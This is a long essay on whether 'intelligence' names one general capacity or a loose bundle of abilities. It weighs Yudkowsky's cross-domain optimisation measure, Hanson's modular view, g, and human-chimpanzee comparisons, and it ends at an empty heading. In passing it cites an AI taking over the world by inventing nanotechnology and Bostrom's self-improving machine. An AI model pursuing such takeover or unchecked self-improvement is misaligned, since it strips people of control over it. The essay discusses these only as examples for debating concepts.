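# Is intelligence one capacity behind economies and science, or only a loose label?

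## What the question asks

Intelligence, in ordinary use, is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Writers on psychology, economics and artificial intelligence also use the word to explain why humans alone among animals make cars, prove theorems and run economies. Chimpanzees make tools to forage for termites and New Caledonian crows build hooked tools to catch insects, but Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, found no evidence that any animal besides humans does science.

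One view is that a single capacity for steering events towards goals lies behind both economies and science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated this view boldly in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, writing that "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire". The argument is that our distant ancestors didn't survive by building moon rockets, so evolution can't have given humans an instinct for rocketry as it gave beavers one for building dams. Humans must have learned rocketry with an ability that also works in other domains, meaning fields with their own facts and skills, such as shipbuilding, chess or chemistry. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still hold this view in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that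 generality comes in degrees and concede that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of it.

The rival view is that "intelligence" is a loose name for a bundle of unlike things. The economist Robin Hanson wrote on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2014 that the word just means average ability across many mental tasks. He thinks a brain is full of separate, well-honed modules, and that human modules differ from those of other primates by just enough to let innovations pass from person to person. He compares intelligence to industry. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming might have imagined a single object that a blacksmith could forge, but real industry is spread over thousands of sites and grew out of thousands of inventions. On this view, "intelligence" explains very little about how cars and economies came about, because it only names the result.

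Leading AI researchers hold both positions. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that humans only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains are extremely general, since they evolved for hunting and gathering and went on to produce science and the Boeing 747. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025) records the exchange. The two were partly discussing different things. LeCun was considering tasks humans do badly, such as searching a tree of chess moves, and Hassabis the range of things humans have learned to do at all.

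### Four meanings

Psychologists mostly use "intelligence" for differences in test scores among people. Pothos and Widdows report that these scores predict school results, job performance and how long people live. But a theory of why some people score higher than others need not explain why humans are more intelligent than other animals, and Pothos and Widdows conclude that the testing tradition offers little insight into what sets humans apart.

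The blogger Scott Alexander moves from comparing people to comparing species in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He notes that students who do well on the verbal half of the SAT, an American university admissions test, tend to do well on the mathematical half. He adds that humans beat chimpanzees, cows and fish at both halves, and that the language model GPT-4 beats its predecessors at both. All of this is true, but the observation about students doesn't support the ones about cows and language models. Students differ partly because of schooling, nutrition and exposure to lead, none of which explains why humans outperform cows. Alexander does offer separate grounds for ranking species, chiefly the number of neurons.

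Yudkowsky uses "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from other animals, and he complains that his listeners hear "book smarts" instead. They tell him that a successful career takes more than intelligence and mention charisma, which also comes from the brain. People also shift from the difference between species to a broader meaning, the power to achieve goals by any means. An example is the remark that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions, which set off a conversation between two researchers, Lukas Gloor and Tobias Baumann. In *Tool use and intelligence*, Baumann answered that a lone human without technology rules the Earth no more than a lion does. He argued that the advantage lies in weapons, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution to develop. The remark moves from a difference between brains to a claim about everything humans can use against a lion.

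Goal-achieving power is also the sense closest to the loose working definition that MIRI took from Yudkowsky, efficient cross-domain optimisation. An argument that starts with this sense can shift back to treating intelligence as something like a test score. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) finds such a shift in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that designing AI is one of the mental tasks humans perform, so a machine that surpasses humans at all such tasks will surpass them at designing AI, and can improve itself. Here "intelligence" means broad competence. He then has the machine's intelligence grow at a rate proportional to its current level, which makes the growth exponential. That step requires intelligence to be a single quantity, because a collection of separate skills has no one level to put into the equation. A commenter replied that a machine could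 make progress on several skills at once. That seems right, and it supports the idea of self-improvement, but the simple equation still needs a single quantity.

Finally, people speak of the intelligence of a group, a firm or a whole economy. Fortune (2026), reporting the views of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, describes superintelligence as AI smarter than all humans combined. Bostrom, as quoted by Overcoming Bias, describes a graph with a "human baseline" for what one adult can do with the usual information and technology, and a higher "civilization baseline" for the combined capability of humanity. Although the graph puts both on one scale, humanity's combined capability depends on specialists who know different things, and on the markets, laboratories and archives that connect them. If a machine beat every individual at every test, we would still not know whether it could outproduce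 all of them working together.

### Ability and power

Gloor proposed separating differences in innate cognitive algorithms, roughly how a brain processes information before it gains experience, from what those algorithms produce after a lifetime of goal-directed learning and practice with tools. Baumann wanted to keep the word "intelligence" for innate cognitive ability and to call the ability to achieve goals "power". The two usually go together, but not always. In Gloor's example, a lion would eat Einstein, but not necessarily an indigenous hunter who has experience protecting himself from lions.

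Baumann's definition of intelligence as an innate ability has the advantage of making "humans achieve so much because they are intelligent" a claim about causes, which could turn out false. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve goals, the sentence would be true by definition.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and point out that modern humans can alter the planet's climate although they differ little in biology from their remote ancestors. Better knowledge and technology made the difference. This is a strong argument about change over time, but it does not settle the comparison with other species, because those same ancestors could take up tools that a lion could not. Gloor doubts that even a society devoted to producing highly capable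 chimpanzees would have much success.

### Correlation, common factor, common cause

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things go together across a group. At 1, a person's score on one test exactly determines their score on the other. At 0, knowing one score doesn't improve a straight-line prediction of the other. The two halves of the SAT correlate at 0.72, according to Astral Codex Ten. Squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, which means that one score predicts about half of the variation in the other. With the other half unexplained, a person can still be a brilliant writer and bad at arithmetic.

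When many measurements all correlate, a statistician can often account for the pattern with a single quantity, a common factor. Each person has one value on the factor, and their score on a test is that value times the test's weight, plus a remainder specific to the test. If the units are standardised and the remainders are unrelated, two tests with weights of 0.8 and 0.9 will correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The best-known common factor comes from human mental testing and is called *g*.

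A common cause is stronger than a common factor, because changing a common cause changes all of its effects. A common factor may have no such cause behind it. Hanson notes that most mental tasks use many modules at once, which would be enough to produce a *g* even if the modules varied independently. Suppose a brain has ten modules that vary independently and by the same amount, and a person's score on each task is the sum of the seven modules it uses. Any two tasks must then share at least four modules, so their scores correlate at 4/7, about 0.57, or higher. Every test in a large battery correlates with every other and a strong common factor appears, although nothing in this brain acts on all the modules together.

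### Four grades of reality

How closely the things a word covers are related is a matter of degree, and four grades are enough here. The lowest is the mere label, a word for things that have little to do with one another. Alexander explains that "strength" would be a mere label if arm strength did not correlate with grip strength and neither correlated with winning fights. The concept would then be worthless, and people should drop it. A word can be vague without being a mere label. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) points out that engineers made decades of progress on self-driving cars without a precise definition of one.

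In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, Magnus Vinding treats measured intelligence as a summary index, which usefully adds up many things without being their cause. Vinding, a writer who regards the mind as a collection of tools, compares it with a country's GDP, a single, highly informative number that predicts a great deal but depends on countless things. He even thinks that global GDP is a better indicator than an IQ score of how well a randomly chosen person can achieve a wide variety of goals. A government can raise GDP only through the cars, haircuts and other items that go into it. The comparison is weak in one respect, because mental test scores rise and fall together, and anyone who calls them an index still has to explain why. GDP doesn't depend on such a pattern, since statisticians add up its components at market prices and could do so even if car-making and hairdressing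 never rose and fell together.

Strength itself belongs a step higher, as a common cause made of several parts. Alexander holds that all concepts are bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" can summarize an endless list of claims about weights, boxing and grip because nearly all of them will be true or false together. The shorthand fails for Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might box better and the other lift more. The correlations have real causes, including age, testosterone and training, several of which affect all the muscles at once. Alexander thinks intelligence is real in the same way, and names genes, brain size and the insulation of nerve fibres among its causes. *General intelligence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, likewise describes a set of factors in human brains that sum to one central capability.

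He also compares the SAT figure of 0.72 with the correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands, which is 0.76. The similarity is weaker evidence for a single capacity than it seems, because the ten-module brain could produce similar numbers. Strength counts as a single capacity because steroids make muscles grow all over the body, and the case for intelligence needs evidence of that kind.

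The highest grade is a single mechanism that every ability depends on. The view Yudkowsky and Soares defend does not require one, though Yudkowsky's phrase "one trick" sounds as if it does. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* compares intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles have very little in common inside, but all count as engines because each turns some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, a stock market predicts prices and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, though neither works like a brain inside. The word "engine" is useful even though a better rocket fuel would not improve electric motors or muscles. A claim of single mechanism therefore has to be about one kind of system, such as the human brain.

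### Telling the grades apart

Three kinds of evidence bear on which grade is right: whether abilities correlate, what happens when somebody changes the supposed cause, and whether a measure taken in familiar domains predicts performance in a new one.

| Grade | Correlation | Changing the supposed cause | Prediction in a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere label | Little or none | There is nothing to change | Fails |
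| Summary index | Possible | Only the altered component moves | Works where the new domain uses the same components |
| Common cause made of several parts | Clear | Each of several levers moves many abilities | Works fairly well, with exceptions |
| Single mechanism | Strong | One lever moves everything | Works well |

Correlation between abilities is the easiest evidence to get but the least decisive, because abilities can correlate just as readily if intelligence is only an index as if it is a common cause. Interventions distinguish the two. Hanson's version of the bundle view predicts that, because intelligence is many good modules, there is "no one place to improve it". Iodine supplements, which according to Alexander raised whole populations by a few IQ points, seem to be evidence against this. To count fully, the gain has to appear across many abilities and not only in test scores,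 because practice at taking tests also raises scores in every subject without necessarily making anybody better at anything else.

To predict how a system will do in new domains, Yudkowsky and Soares advise looking more at how much it learns than at how much it knows. They imagine two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the shop and the office, and Beth studies a map. Both get to work without trouble, and the difference shows only when they need to find an unfamiliar address. Real cases are harder to interpret. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander reasonably reads this as evidence both for and against a general capacity: a man who stood out for chess alone scored in the top one per cent on other tasks, yet the best chess player in the world probably scored below some professors at the local university. The choice of domains matters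 too. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues, in a paper described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, argue that people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. If they are right, tests that humans devise will tend to make humans look more general than they are.

### Three separate claims

People who say that intelligence explains civilisation usually make three claims at once, and each could be true without the next. The claims are that a shared capacity exists, that one scale can measure it, and that it explains output such as cars, theorems and economies.

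A capacity can be real even if no single scale can rank everyone who has it. In Alexander's example, Einstein is plainly smarter than a toddler, but there may be no fact about whether he was smarter than Beethoven. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can rank species along one dimension of intelligence is therefore an argument against the scale, and the capacity could still exist. A single scale may also describe some minds better than others. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* warns that a single figure for the "overall intelligence" of Google Maps or the chess computer Deep Blue would obscure important skills and deficits, and says there is no obvious reason to expect a number as informative as *g* for AI systems. Conversely, a scale can be useful without measuring a single capacity, as GDP is.

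The claim about output is stronger still, because output depends on more than intelligence. Vinding remarks that a competent head on a body without arms or legs would not escape a lion. Similarly, a capable population may lack materials, machines or workable institutions. The answer also depends on which difference we want to explain. An ability that all humans share, and that has changed little in the last few thousand years, could explain why humans have cars and chimpanzees do not, but not why the Romans had none.

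## Intelligence defined as efficient optimisation across domains

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation in an October 2008 post on the blog where he and Hanson both wrote. He started from optimisation power, which people, chess programs and natural selection all have, and narrowed it by requiring that an intelligent process work in many domains and use few resources.

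### Optimisation power

Optimisation power is the ability to bring about outcomes that rank high in a preference ordering, measured by how rare such outcomes are among the possibilities. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms make a car, and most of those that do make a worse one, for instance with the parts of the air conditioner in the wrong places. The Corolla isn't the best possible car, but its designers still found one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that are at least as good.

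To put a number on this, count all the possible outcomes, count those at least as good as the one reached, and take a logarithm:

bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one reached)

The logarithm counts how many halvings would shrink the whole space to the size of the target. Suppose an engineer has 1,024 possible designs for a bridge and builds the fourth best. Four designs are at least as good as that one, and 1,024 / 4 = 256 = 2⁸, so the engineer scores 8 bits. The best design would score 10 bits, and one ranked in the middle would score 1 bit. A score of 20 bits means the target is about a millionth of the space.

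The formula does not require a mind. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess, optimises chessboards. Natural selection optimises living things for passing on their genes, and it produced bees and beavers without planning either. Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to call something an optimiser when we can predict the result better from its goal than from its inner workings. A spectator could predict that Deep Blue would win without being able to predict any of its moves, but nobody can tell where the balls will stop after a billiard shot without following the collisions.

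The formula requires a preference ordering, and Hanson commented that, without some limit on the preferences we consider, we could explain any behaviour as optimising something. We could say that last week's lottery machine wanted the numbers it drew. Yudkowsky's answer, which *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) sets out at more length, is that we should attribute a goal to something only if doing so shortens our total description of what happens, including the words we spend on the goal. We don't need to attribute a desire for heads to a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" is already as short as a description can get. Describing the lottery machine's supposed wish takes as many words as describing the draw. This seems to me a good answer, and it means we can be wrong to call something an optimiser.

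High scores can also come from things other than intelligence. Hanson pointed out that wealth and power let people achieve unlikely goals too. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to a huge abandoned bank account and so gains more optimisation power than Einstein, though nobody would call him more intelligent. A third imagined a brilliant AI on a computer with no connection to the outside world, which would score zero because it could not affect anything. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain.

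### Many domains

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither builds what the other does. A human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Deep Blue, like the bee and the beaver, was confined to one domain, chess. Yudkowsky remarks that if Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. A kick takes far less optimisation than searching hundreds of millions of positions a second, but Deep Blue had no model of kicks and no way to resist one. A tiger can likewise be defeated with poisoned meat, even though it will follow a person who runs and wait under a tree for one who climbs.

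No mind can work in every domain. The "no free lunch" theorems in mathematics imply that no method of learning or searching does better than the others when averaged over all possible worlds, most of which are pure disorder. Yudkowsky therefore claims only that humans can learn about fairly simple processes in orderly worlds. Those processes still span a very wide range, from the deep sea to outer space.

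Breadth comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the chess program, could not play draughts. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast it with AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm later broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games, but it could not have fetched milk from a shop.

If breadth were the only condition, natural selection would count as highly intelligent, because it can act on any effect of a gene, however indirect, that changes how many copies of the gene survive.

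### Few resources

Natural selection has to test every design on real organisms, whereas engineers can rule out most bad designs without building them because they reason about whole classes of designs at once. Yudkowsky cites the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do more in an hour than evolution could in a billion years. Humans still cannot build a butterfly, but evolution had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10⁴⁴ experiments. He thinks human engineers given as much time and as many experiments would produce something far better than biology.

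A commenter on *Optimization* gave another reason to count the resources used. If evaluations, time and materials are all unlimited, the best way to solve most problems is to try every possibility. So Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing speed and sensory bandwidth, but he thought using more of these resources to get the same result should lower the score.

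It isn't obvious which resources to count. Time is a natural choice, and would turn the measure into bits per second. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), considered this but pointed out that the score would then rise with clock speed, and running a desk calculator a billion times faster doesn't make it intelligent.

Another reader compared a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader with a phone that thinks like a second-grader and uses a thousandth of the resources. If intelligence is optimisation power divided by resources, the phone is far more intelligent. Most people would say the supercomputer is, and I think that is the normal use of the word. Yudkowsky prefers to say that the supercomputer has more optimisation power. His usage is consistent, but anyone who worries about what a machine could do to the world, or hopes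 for what it could invent, will care about the supercomputer.

### The dispute with Hanson

Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources "really won't do". He recommended a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs used, and said the hard part would be working out which input counts as "intelligence". He noted that even for human IQ, which psychologists have studied extensively, it is hard to say how output varies with the score across tasks and circumstances. He did not see how to do this for arbitrary systems.

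Yudkowsky replied on 29 October with *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), which begins with his requirements for a definition. It should separate what intelligence does from how human intelligence looks. By analogy, being told that anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly teaches nothing to someone who hopes to build an aeroplane. The definition should also be quantitative without being parochial, unlike the "Fly-Q" test he imagines the Wright brothers using, which is standardised on the average pigeon. It should allow creative shortcuts, such as taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand in chess. Finally, it should rate highly anything that can build a shell of solar collectors around a star, and give a low rating to anything that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

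Two of the requirements explain why he counts rare outcomes instead of adding up utility, the numerical value an agent places on outcomes. He wants to compare minds with different goals, but utilities have no common unit, since multiplying all of an agent's utilities by five leaves its choices unchanged. He also wants to recognise intelligence by watching a system, without assuming in advance what it is trying to do. He would have liked a practical test too, but gave that up because nobody can calculate optimisation power exactly for a real-world problem.

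He gave way almost completely on the division itself. He compares one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations to another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, yet the second is probably much better designed. A random searcher needs about 2⁴⁰ tries, roughly a trillion, to reach 40 bits, and doubling the number of tries gains it only one more bit, so a mind that gains 40 bits from a doubling has a far better method. Another oddity of the ratio is that the random searcher's score per try keeps falling the longer it searches, although its method never changes.

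Yudkowsky did not think economics had a ready replacement. Economists compare unlike inputs and outputs by their market prices, but somebody has to set those prices, and a society whose hedge funds are stupid will set them badly. We also can't use an economy's own prices to measure how intelligent that economy is. Ideas are especially hard to price, since a second copy of a design adds almost nothing to the first. Hanson replied that grouping and measuring the inputs would be even harder without markets. Both seem right to me. Hanson's objection rules out the ratio, and Yudkowsky's reply shows that a production function assumes much of what he was hoping to define.

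Yudkowsky then conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of minds and leaves others, such as Einstein and Beethoven, unranked. One mind ranks above another if it does at least as well on every problem with the same resources, and better on some. This may be enough to put human engineers above natural selection, but Bostrom's equation for self-improvement requires a number rather than a ranking.

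The next day he challenged economists. He argued that any account of how an economy makes cars needs to explain where the car design comes from, and that a search for the source will lead to humans, whose common genes build a common kind of brain. He had already pointed out that all the data on the market value of IQ concern differences among humans, and had asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. One reader asked what this would let an economist predict that standard economics does not. The question is fair, because an ability all humans share can't explain why the Romans, who also had it, had no cars.

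### A ten-million-bit problem

A commenter named Toby tested the measure on two tasks. In the first, a program has to output ten million bits that are all the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a correct answer scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can produce it. In the second, the ten million bits have to make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. This task is much harder, but it scores lower because vastly more strings qualify.

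Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see the short program immediately. A mind too dim to see it, working with a black box that only accepts or rejects whole strings, would have to guess, and would take longer to hit one of the two constant strings than to hit a song. He concluded that bits measure the raw improbability of a result, and that we should build our sense of what is impressive on that. One way is to consider programs instead of strings, and measure how soon one that solves the problem turns up in a list of possible programs. The constant string is then trivial, because its program is among the shortest.

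Another participant answered that the black box matters a great deal. If it graded each attempt, the searcher could learn from its failures, and the string would again be much easier than the song. A commenter called David had made a similar point about landscapes. Imagine a climber looking for the highest point on each of two maps of the same size, one with a single hill and the other with a mountain range. The target is equally small on both, so success scores the same number of bits. But a climber who keeps walking uphill will succeed on the first map and probably get stuck on a minor peak on the second.

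The measure can also give absurdly low scores. If an AI's only goal is that a particular coin should not land heads on its next toss, half of the possible outcomes satisfy that goal, so the AI can never score more than about one bit. Its score would be no higher even if it vaporised the coin and then searched the universe to make sure nobody had tricked it.

Yudkowsky's reply successfully defends bits as a measure of improbability. But it implies that the bits scored on a single problem tell us very little about intelligence, which depends almost entirely on the other two conditions. He said it is more natural to talk of optimised performance on many problems than on one. Someone who can write a program that prints ten million zeros, compose the song and then pick up an unfamiliar task has shown more than the program, which can only print zeros. Toby asked which problems should count, since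 the no-free-lunch theorems rule out using all of them. He also asked whether Yudkowsky could work through a single example that gave a figure for intelligence and not just for optimisation power. Neither the formula nor the division by resources gives such a figure.

### What to count

Toby's example has a definite list of equally weighted possibilities, but most real problems don't. Another reader asked Yudkowsky how he would choose a measure, meaning a rule for how much each possible outcome weighs. The choice can change the answer a lot. If the catalogue of 1,024 bridge designs listed each of the best four in sixteen colours and every other design in one, it would have 1,084 entries. Of these, 64 would be at least as good as the engineer's choice, so the same bridge would score about 4 bits instead of 8.

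Many search spaces also have no natural limit. One commenter gave the example of searching for a short program that reproduces the human genome. Someone who tries short programs first does the same work whether the maximum size is one gigabyte or ten. But if every program has equal weight, the larger maximum adds about 72 billion bits to the score for finding the same program. Another commenter suggested giving more weight to short programs, which would remove most of this effect but make the score depend on the programming language.

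Yudkowsky's rule is to use the probabilities that outcomes would have if nothing were optimising. This is clear enough for a coin, but for a Corolla it could mean a random heap of atoms or random pieces of metal bolted together, which give enormously different figures. He also noted that people tend to start from a baseline of human common sense, so a program that does far better than chance but worse than a village idiot seems to them to have no intelligence. He regarded the measure as an ideal to approximate, like perfect reasoning with probabilities, and did not expect anyone to calculate it for everyday problems.

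A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The engineer scores 8 bits whether the fourth-best bridge is slightly better than the fifth or lasts a century longer.

Later writers have not agreed on a better measure. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), someone asked whether there was an agreed measure. One person replied that Yudkowsky's was of little practical use, and another that nobody had made a formal version. More than a decade after the original posts, mattmacdermott (2023) was still asking in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* whether optimisation could become a quantity like information, which was vague until Claude Shannon showed how to measure it in bits.

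### Pointing first, defining later

Yudkowsky took a different approach in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which is about the returns a machine would get from improving its own thinking. He defined his terms extensionally, by pointing to examples. He argued that a definition is part of a theory, and that we can point to a phenomenon before we can define it. People could point at a campfire and ask "Why is fire hot?" long before any chemist could define fire as rapid oxidation. That definition came with the theory of combustion, and forbidding people to discuss fire without a definition would only have delayed the theory. Similarly, we can point to what humans do and chimpanzees don't, call whatever is responsible "intelligence", and start investigating.

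This definition is a good answer to anyone who says that we can't discuss intelligence until we have defined it. It's a weaker answer to the complaint in *The Futility of Intelligence* that the word adds nothing to an explanation. The essay suggests deleting the word from a sentence to see if anything changes. Saying that an AI takes over the world "by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" tells us no more than saying that it does so by inventing nanotechnology. Likewise, "humans build cars because they are good at optimising across domains" adds nothing to "humans build cars" if the cars are our only evidence that humans are good at it.

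The word "intelligence" can be more than a loose label when it lets us predict abilities we haven't already listed. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov gives us no reason to expect it to play draughts, but if a person learns chess well, we expect them to be able to learn draughts too. This applies Yudkowsky's rule for attributing goals to breadth of ability: the label has to shorten the description of what happens next.

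Pointing at examples cannot show whether they share one cause. People who pointed at fire might well have pointed at the sun too, which is hot for a different reason, nuclear fusion. Cars, economies and science might share a cause, as several campfires do, or have different causes, as a campfire and the sun do. A reader of *Optimization* raised a version of this worry in 2008. He thought he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but probably only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and said this was one reason he spoke of "optimization processes" and not just of optimisers. Including the whole process makes the concept easier to defend, but the optimisation power behind a Corolla then belongs partly to other people's discoveries, and the formula gives no way to divide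 it up.

I think pointing at intelligence postpones an answer to the charge of vagueness. The answer would have to come from a formal theory of generality, and Yudkowsky and Soares conceded in 2025 that nobody has one yet. They write that we are even further from pinning down generality than intelligence. They can say that a mind is more general if it predicts and steers in a wider range of environments, despite a wider range of complicated challenges, but they cannot quantify environments and challenges in a way that would make this a formal definition. They mention the formula for universal intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007 only in a note. They are confident that humans are more general than fruit flies, which requires only a partial ordering. But a partial ordering would not show how much more general a human is than a chimpanzee, or whether the difference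 is large enough to account for an economy.

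## The argument that one capacity explains human achievement

The main argument for a single capacity does not need a measure of generality, because it starts from a comparison. Humans share about 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large. Yet humans have landed probes on Mars and proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and chimpanzees have done nothing remotely similar. The argument has four premises:

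1. Humans outdo other primates in a great many domains at once.
2. Most of these domains are too recent for evolution to have supplied a special skill for each.
3. Being better at all of them together calls for something shared.
4. The shared thing is cognitive, meaning that it lies in how humans learn and think.

The conclusion is that humans owe their achievements to a mental capacity that chimpanzees lack or have much less of.

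Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the example of the peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles an hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface of the sea. Neither animal can do what the other does, but humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed themselves.

### Shared subproblems

A single capacity can help with both shipbuilding and algebra only if the two involve some of the same mental work. The LessWrong article on general intelligence, first published on the explanatory website Arbital, suggests what that work might be. In its example, an ancient Greek who knows nothing about brains watches a ship captain, a smith and a spear fighter. Ships, anvils and spears seem like unrelated subjects, and learning to fight with a spear doesn't even teach a man to fight with a sword and shield.

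Someone who knew a little neuroscience might see more in common among the three men. All three break a long job into stages and the stages into practised moves, which may be one of the things the cerebral cortex does. They also correct their movements as they make them, which neuroscientists attribute to the cerebellum. If humans have a larger or better cortex and cerebellum than chimpanzees, they will learn all three trades better, even though they did not evolve to do any of them.

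The author calls this example hugely oversimplified. Learning to build ships also takes the motivation to keep practising for years, among much else. The proposal is that many different tasks contain the same subproblems, or pieces of mental work, so a brain that gets better at one subproblem gets better at every task that contains it. But nobody has a list of the subproblems, so nobody can count how many of them two tasks share.

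How far ability at one task carries over to another depends on how much the tasks have in common. A machine that can drive blue cars can also drive red ones, because both involve the same unpredictable roads. An engineer who wanted it to drive only blue cars would have to add something to stop it from driving red ones, so it is absurd to deny that there is any general ability to drive cars. But a few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses, so it is also absurd to insist that a program needs an algorithm deep enough to do anything a human can. Most of the pairs of tasks we care about fall somewhere between these extremes. A machine that is superhumanly good at engineering might or might not be close to understanding human psychology, and we can't tell which from either extreme.

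The author thinks we intuitively underestimate how much such tasks have in common, because we can see the ship and the anvil but not the motor control. Learning about the cortex and cerebellum made the three trades look more alike. When the article was written, nobody knew how to build a machine that could learn as many domains as a human, so some of what the tasks share must still have been undiscovered. If we can foresee that new evidence will make tasks look more alike, we should already assume that they share more than we can see.

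The rule about foreseeable evidence is sound, but not every discovery has shown that abilities have more in common than we thought. Some people seriously predicted that superhuman Go would require general AI, but a specialised program got there first, so they had overestimated how much Go shares with other tasks. *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, describes food-storing birds whose excellent memory for places typically doesn't help them with other kinds of problem. *A Modular Mind?* notes that brain damage in humans can destroy some abilities and spare others. The argument from intuition therefore gives only a weak reason to expect abilities to have more in common than we see, and it doesn't show how much more.

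Burkart and colleagues suggested a more direct test: teach animals to solve a problem in one domain and check whether they can apply the solution in another. When they wrote, nobody had checked whether rodents or primates with high general scores were better at this. In a reply, Ruben Arslan and colleagues argued that if a core ability exists, training it should also improve distant abilities, and that studies of humans had not established such an effect.

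A failure of training to transfer between skills would be weaker evidence against a single capacity than Arslan's group suggests. The LessWrong author already accepts that a trained spear fighter has to learn the sword from the beginning. If the two skills share subproblems, people who learn the spear quickly will also tend to learn the sword quickly. Testing this means timing how fast people learn several unfamiliar things, which is harder than testing them before and after a training course.

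### Why pigeons don't explain flight

The LessWrong author does not support the argument with *g*, the common factor in human test scores, for the reason behind Yudkowsky's joke about the "Fly-Q" test. Somebody trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all. It would be a distraction to measure many pigeons and extract a factor that predicts which ones fly faster or turn more tightly.

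Every healthy pigeon has wings, so having wings cannot explain why one healthy pigeon is faster than another. A statistician who studied only the differences might find parasites or worn feathers, but would never find out that wings matter. In the same way, whatever all humans have and chimpanzees lack adds nothing to the differences among humans. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* argues in technical terms that *g* is a feature of the population sampled and does not measure how general any one agent is.

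The LessWrong author gives *g* some weight because there would probably be no IQ without general intelligence, but finds the comparison between species much stronger. That comparison hints that a species' ability to land probes on Mars correlates with its ability to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison covers only two species, and any two traits that differ between them correlate perfectly. Humans also have less body hair than chimpanzees, so the same comparison would show a correlation between hairlessness and space travel. We need data from many species to show that abilities rise together across species.

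### How far ahead humans are

Chimpanzees are better than humans at some mental tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives two examples from a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich: some tests of working memory, and games in which the best strategy is to choose at random.

Young children are not far ahead of apes either. Burkart and colleagues describe a study in which 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children took the same 16 tests. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, which covered space, quantities and causes, but they were ahead on the social ones, such as learning from others and following a gaze. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, add that children don't seem to beat other flexible tool-users at making tools on their own until they are eight or nine.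 One such task is bending a wire into a hook, which a crow has also done.

These results come from two-year-olds, so they don't rule out a broad lead in adult humans. But they show that any broad lead takes years to appear, and humans spend those years learning from other people. Laland and Seed also report that later research has undermined every scientific attempt they know of to isolate a uniquely human mental ability. For example, scrub jays store more food in a room where they have previously found no breakfast, and apes will pass up a small reward to take a tool that they can use only later.

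The premise that humans lead in many domains holds if it is about what adults can learn to do, but it is less secure as a count of separate domains. Building a space probe takes mathematics, metallurgy and rocketry, so listing all four as human successes partly counts the same success several times. Humans also choose what goes on the list, so LeCun's worry about blind spots applies here too. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *More Than One Cognition* reports a related complaint that animal research assumes skills cluster in animals as they do in people.

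### From recent domains to a shared cause

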